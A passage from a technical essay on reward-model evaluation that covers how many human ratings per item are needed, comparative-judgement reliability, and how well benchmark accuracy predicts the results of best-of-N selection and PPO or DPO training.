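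Reward model scores also correlate less with human ratings where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a high scorer on the original RewardBench, was 0.25 on all 500 items but about 0.11 on the roughly 300 with the most disagreement. Noisier human ratings would lower the correlation even for a perfect reward model, so the lower correlation isn't good evidence that the model is worse on items people disagree on.

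### Why simulations give different answers

Some prominent research recommends many more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulated ratings because no existing dataset has enough ratings to test the question directly. They fitted probability distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people. From these distributions they generated three sets of ratings: one for people, one for an ideal model A with the same distribution as people, and one for a model B with a slightly altered distribution. They then varied the number of items and ratings per item and checked how easily a significance test could detect that A was better.

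The best split between items and ratings per item depended on the metric. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's mean rating and the human one, worked better with more ratings per item, in some cases as many as 100. Even with 1,000 items, at least 25 ratings per item were needed to reach significance with this metric. More items worked better for Wins, which counts the items on which model A is closer than model B to the human rating.

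This is because a small change in an item's error changes mean absolute error but can leave Wins the same. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins. If new raters move A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so steadier ratings would not have changed the result. Pairwise accuracy also scores each comparison as right or wrong, so it should behave more like Wins.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Their accuracy metric compares a model's most common answer with the most common human one. In a simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model scored higher in 86 percent of runs with one rating on each of 2,500 items, 70 percent with five on each of 500, and 65 percent with ten on each of 250. Ties probably explain part of the decline, since two models get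 identical scores more often on a small test, but the decline is consistent with the calculation for majority votes.

The paper's main conclusion, however, is that more than ten ratings per item are often best and that 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. This applies mostly to metrics that compare the whole range of human opinion with the range of a model's answers. Korn and Welty (2026) make the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They warn that one to five raters per item are often too few, but recommend adding items rather than raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

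A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real ratings instead of drawing from fitted distributions. For accuracy, one rating per item was still best on the toxicity data, but the best number rose from one in the 2025 simulation to 40 on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from two to 100 on a set of texts rated for offensiveness. The numbers may be high because the AI models in these simulations also give several answers per item, so a larger number reduces noise in the models' results as well as in the human label. Reward models that output a numerical score would gain nothing from the extra model answers. None of these simulations used preference pairs, so I put more weight on the direct calculation.

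The follow-up's more important finding for reward models is that an evaluation can need more ratings when the same people rate many items. In the toxicity dataset, the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those groups together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budgets (250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 in this range), so the real increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

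A rater who likes long answers likes them in every pair, so 5,000 labels from five people contain much less information about people in general than 5,000 labels from 500 people. Labeling more pairs with the same five raters doesn't fix this. One label per pair therefore works best when the labels come from many people and the evaluator assigns pairs to them at random.

### Comparative judgement of essays

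Education researchers have studied how many pairwise judgments are enough for much longer, but to answer a different question. In comparative judgement, assessors see two pieces of student work and say which is better. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a score for each piece. The usual measure of reliability is scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = (SD² − MSE)/SD²

Here SD² is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. SSR estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays. It is much like a generalizability coefficient, with essays in place of reward models.

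Published recommendations are easy to misread because some give the number of comparisons each essay appears in, while others give the total number of decisions divided by the number of essays. Each decision involves two essays, so the first number is twice the second.

| Source | Appearances per essay | Decisions per essay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of 49 assessments (2019) | 10 to 14 | 5 to 7 | SSR of 0.70 |
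| The same meta-analysis | 26 to 37 | 13 to 19 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Simulation (2021) | 41 | 21 | An accurate estimate of reliability |
| Meta-analysis of 101 datasets (2025) | 20 | 10 | SSR of 0.80 |

The figure of 41 comes from *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022). In the most demanding case the researchers simulated, with 20 essays of fairly similar quality, 41 is the number of appearances at which SSR is unlikely to overstate the true reliability or fall more than 0.10 below it. The order of the essays may be reliable well before that, but SSR can't yet be trusted to show it.

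In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected 101 datasets, mostly from education, and concluded that ten decisions per essay are generally enough. They also recommended raising the usual SSR threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. To test the threshold, they split each study's assessors into two random groups and calculated separate scores from each. When SSR within one group was above 0.8, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases.

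The number of comparisons explained only 28 percent of the variation in SSR between studies, so ten is a rough guide. SSR stayed below 0.8 in three sessions in which members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas, even with more than 100 appearances per item, probably because people like different foods. Preferences between chatbot answers may also depend partly on taste.

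These are the numbers of judgments needed to rank a set of responses, not to rank reward models. Applying the rule to the 256 responses per prompt in RETA would take 2,560 decisions per prompt, or 256,000 for all 100 prompts. That would give a good human ranking of the responses, but the reward models would still be tested on only 100 prompts.

The rule may be too optimistic even for ordering responses. By a rough calculation, 20 appearances give an SSR of about 0.84 when the true scores have a variance of 1.59, a realistic value for student essays according to the 2022 simulation. If the responses are closer in quality and the variance is 0.25, SSR is only about 0.54. Answers from similar language models could easily be that close.

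Some comparative judgement systems choose pairs adaptively, matching essays with similar scores so far. This is meant to save effort, but it inflates SSR. Suppose 100 essays are equally good and some win their first few comparisons by luck. The algorithm then pairs the lucky essays with each other. Each wins about half the time, but against opponents with high scores, so its own score stays high. Random pairing would match lucky essays with unlucky ones, and the even results would pull both groups back towards the middle. With adaptive pairing the gap remains, and the SSR formula treats it as a real difference between essays.

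Kinnear and colleagues found a mean SSR of 0.92 in 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive sessions with similar numbers of comparisons. The sessions differed in other ways, so the gap of 0.07 doesn't isolate how much adaptive pairing inflates SSR. A better check is to have two separate groups of assessors judge the same essays, with the algorithm choosing pairs independently for each group, and then correlate the two sets of scores. Splitting the assessors after a single adaptive session is a weaker test, because the pairs in both halves were chosen using the same early judgments and their chance errors.

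## Checking benchmark scores against trained policies

To test whether the reward model that agrees best with the labels also produces the best language model, researchers have to train a language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) against each of several reward models and compare the results with the benchmark scores. More prompts and cleaner labels can't replace this test. Each reward model supplies one data point, so the sample size is the number of reward models.

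### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran such a test for PPE. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. For each prompt, they paired a reward model's top-scoring response, treated as the better one, with a randomly chosen response, treated as the worse one. They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models with each other and with some untrained ones, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

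| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3 | 1172 |

The Arena scores have a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement over the untrained language model, which scored 1178.

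Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome better than any other kind of metric. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses had almost no correlation with the outcome. In the correctness part, average accuracy over the five tests predicted the outcome fairly well, and mathematics was the best single subject. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. This comparison puts RewardBench at a disadvantage, because the researchers had picked popular reward models that already scored well on it, so there was little variation in scores to predict from.

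The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, and it reaches 0.80 when each reward model is judged mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any subject where the reward model is weak. The overall accuracy listed in the table correlates with the Arena scores at 0.71, but this falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models.

### What nine data points can support

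A correlation r has a lopsided error, so the usual method first converts it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent reward models. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With nine models the standard error is 0.41, so z could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.90. Converting back gives a 95 percent interval for r of 0.29 to 0.96.

| Independent reward models | 95 percent interval for an observed 0.8 |
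|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 113 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Nine models are therefore enough to show that accuracy probably has some predictive value, but too few to show whether it is a weak predictor or an excellent one. Even the lower limit of 0.29 for PPE is optimistic, because Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories on the human votes alone, and the highest of that many correlations is likely to be partly luck.

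The benchmark votes, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from the same website, so PPE's human votes may predict the results of trained policies less well for a company whose users want different things.

### Best-of-N selection with 113 reward models

Testing selection takes much less compute because nothing has to be trained. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, including mathematics, code and factual questions. They used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt, then calculated the language model's performance on the selected responses. This performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. If the 113 reward models were independent, the confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91.

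But the 113 reward models are not independent. They include some that the researchers trained themselves from a handful of base models, often with the same data and slightly different settings. If one base model is good at mathematics, a dozen reward models built on it will probably do well on both the benchmark and the selection test. Together, they provide little more evidence than one of them would about whether the benchmark works for other kinds of model.

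The design effect used earlier for pairs from one prompt gives a rough idea of the loss. In an invented example, the 113 models come in families of 11, and models from the same family correlate at 0.7 on both the benchmark and the outcome. For a correlation, the product of these two correlations (0.49) replaces ρ, so the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.49 = 5.9. The 113 models then count as about 19 independent models, and the interval for 0.87 widens to 0.69 to 0.95, which is still good evidence. An analyst with the individual results could check the interval by resampling whole families instead of single reward models.

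All 16 responses came from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The researchers chose a fairly weak one because stronger models got too many answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The 0.87 may therefore not hold when reward models choose among a strong model's responses.

### The PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

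| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 9 | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6 to 41 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 70 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 66 to 67 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but it depends almost entirely on the worst one. Without that model it falls to 0.21, and without all three bad ones it is −0.72. Among the remaining 14, the benchmark score still correlates at 0.65 with best-of-N results, but the models that were best at selecting responses gave the worst results in PPO training.

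The researchers attribute this to lineage. A reward model worked well in PPO when it was built on the language model being trained or a close relative. The Llama-based reward models came from a different branch, although Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model. In runs with the same data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, the policy trained with a Tulu-based reward model scored 60.4, while those trained with two Llama-based ones scored 54.5 and 55.8. Changing the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point did not close the gap. However, all three poor results involve the same Llama model, so the evidence that lineage matters in general is weaker than the size of the effect suggests.

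Within the group of nine, the benchmark score correlates at −0.26 with the PPO result (interval −0.79 to 0.49). The PPO results varied little, so there was hardly anything to predict. Two of these reward models have identical listed settings, yet the language models trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3, a difference equal to two-thirds of the whole group's range.

### Six reward models from two developers

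Ma and colleagues tested whether Personalized RewardBench predicts selection and PPO results for a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used three Skywork and three InternLM2 reward models. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 selection (interval about −0.70 to 0.88) and 0.37 for PPO (about −0.63 to 0.91), though the paper describes the link as strong.

InternLM2-1.8B, clearly last on the benchmark, came second in both downstream tests.

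For best-of-16, the paper also reports a score of 0.92 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that puts the right model first gets at least 0.90, and a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of doing so. The benchmark did identify the best reward model in both tests. The two older benchmarks in the comparison got 0.66 and 0.70, about what random rankings would average.

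The PPO results look unstable. The language model trained with Skywork's 8B reward model scored 0.36 in one domain but 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two, where it had scored between 0.12 and 0.14 before training. The researchers had switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes such collapses more likely.

### Noise on either side lowers the correlation

A weak correlation can mean that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, or only that one of the two sets of scores is noisy. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, then

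observed r = true r × √(reliability of benchmark scores × reliability of outcomes)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.90 and the outcomes have a reliability of 0.80 (both invented). In the earlier decision study, 1,000 prompts gave an Eρ² of 0.90 for a broad mix of reward models. The observed correlation would then be 0.90 × √(0.90 × 0.80), or 0.76. Among closely matched leaders, the same benchmark had an Eρ² of only 0.50, so the observed correlation would fall to 0.57. Expanding the benchmark to 9,000 prompts would bring the correlation back to 0.76, but no number of prompts could raise it above 0.80. Going higher would require more precise outcomes, which means repeating the training runs. The outcomes would probably be less reliable among the leaders too, as in the group of nine Tulu-based models.

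In PPE, noise from the limited number of votes has little effect on the correlation between benchmark accuracy and Arena scores. Each Arena score has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17, so their reliability is about 0.92. The reliability of benchmark accuracy is about 0.98. Correcting for both raises the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.75.

This leaves out the variation between training runs, because each reward model was used to train only one language model. If retraining moved the Arena scores by a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the reliability of the outcomes would drop to 0.71 and the corrected correlation would be about 0.85. The correction widens the interval as it raises the estimate, so it can't make up for having only nine reward models.

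### Is accuracy the right target?

Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* argues that the size of the difference also matters in reinforcement learning. It measures this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across responses the language model is likely to write to a prompt. If four likely responses score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the order may be perfect, but the scores are so close that training favors almost none of them over the others. The paper proves that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows in proportion to (average variance)^(−1/3). A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

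To test this, the researchers treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth and trained five others to imitate it. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had little variance. They put all the models on the same overall scale, then used each to train a small language model. The table shows how well different measures predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the data.

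| Measure | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model trained policies more slowly than less accurate reward models did, so accuracy alone can't guarantee good training. The correlations are much weaker evidence. With six reward models, the interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98, and the negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on a model built to be an exception. The paper notes that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with the gain.

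High reward variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to improve as much. The best reward model also differed between language models. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

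Reward variance is easy to measure because it needs no labels. Half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is an unbiased estimate of it. If the scores follow a bell curve and every prompt has the same variance, four responses to each of 200 prompts give a standard error of about 6 percent of the true value. The responses must come from the language model to be trained, so a public benchmark can't provide one figure that applies to every model.

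Besides variance, accuracy misses faulty reasoning behind correct verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that explain their verdicts. The judges scored 87.9 and 88.5 percent on RewardBench 2 and were equally close on two other benchmarks. Yet a Qwen3-8B model kept improving when trained with the first judge and collapsed when trained with the second. Gemini-3-Pro checked the judges' explanations against reference explanations and found faulty reasoning behind 20 percent of the first judge's correct verdicts and 37 percent of the second's. A comparison of two judges can't establish that the reasoning caused the collapse. But when Lai and colleagues trained judges to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, the language models trained with those judges improved too, although the judges' accuracy hardly changed at the smaller of two sizes.

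*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in the same training recipe. Higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on a chat test, and training with the smallest reward model mainly made the language model's answers longer.

Malik and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call a good accuracy score a prerequisite for RLHF but "not sufficient". Their PPO runs support both parts of that claim, since training went poorly with the deliberately bad reward models and also with the highest-scoring ones. They still recommend the benchmark for choosing a ready-made reward model for best-of-N selection. For PPO, they advise developers to apply the top-scoring model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the top-scoring model. The published score applies only to the original, so the developer would have to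 test the new reward model.
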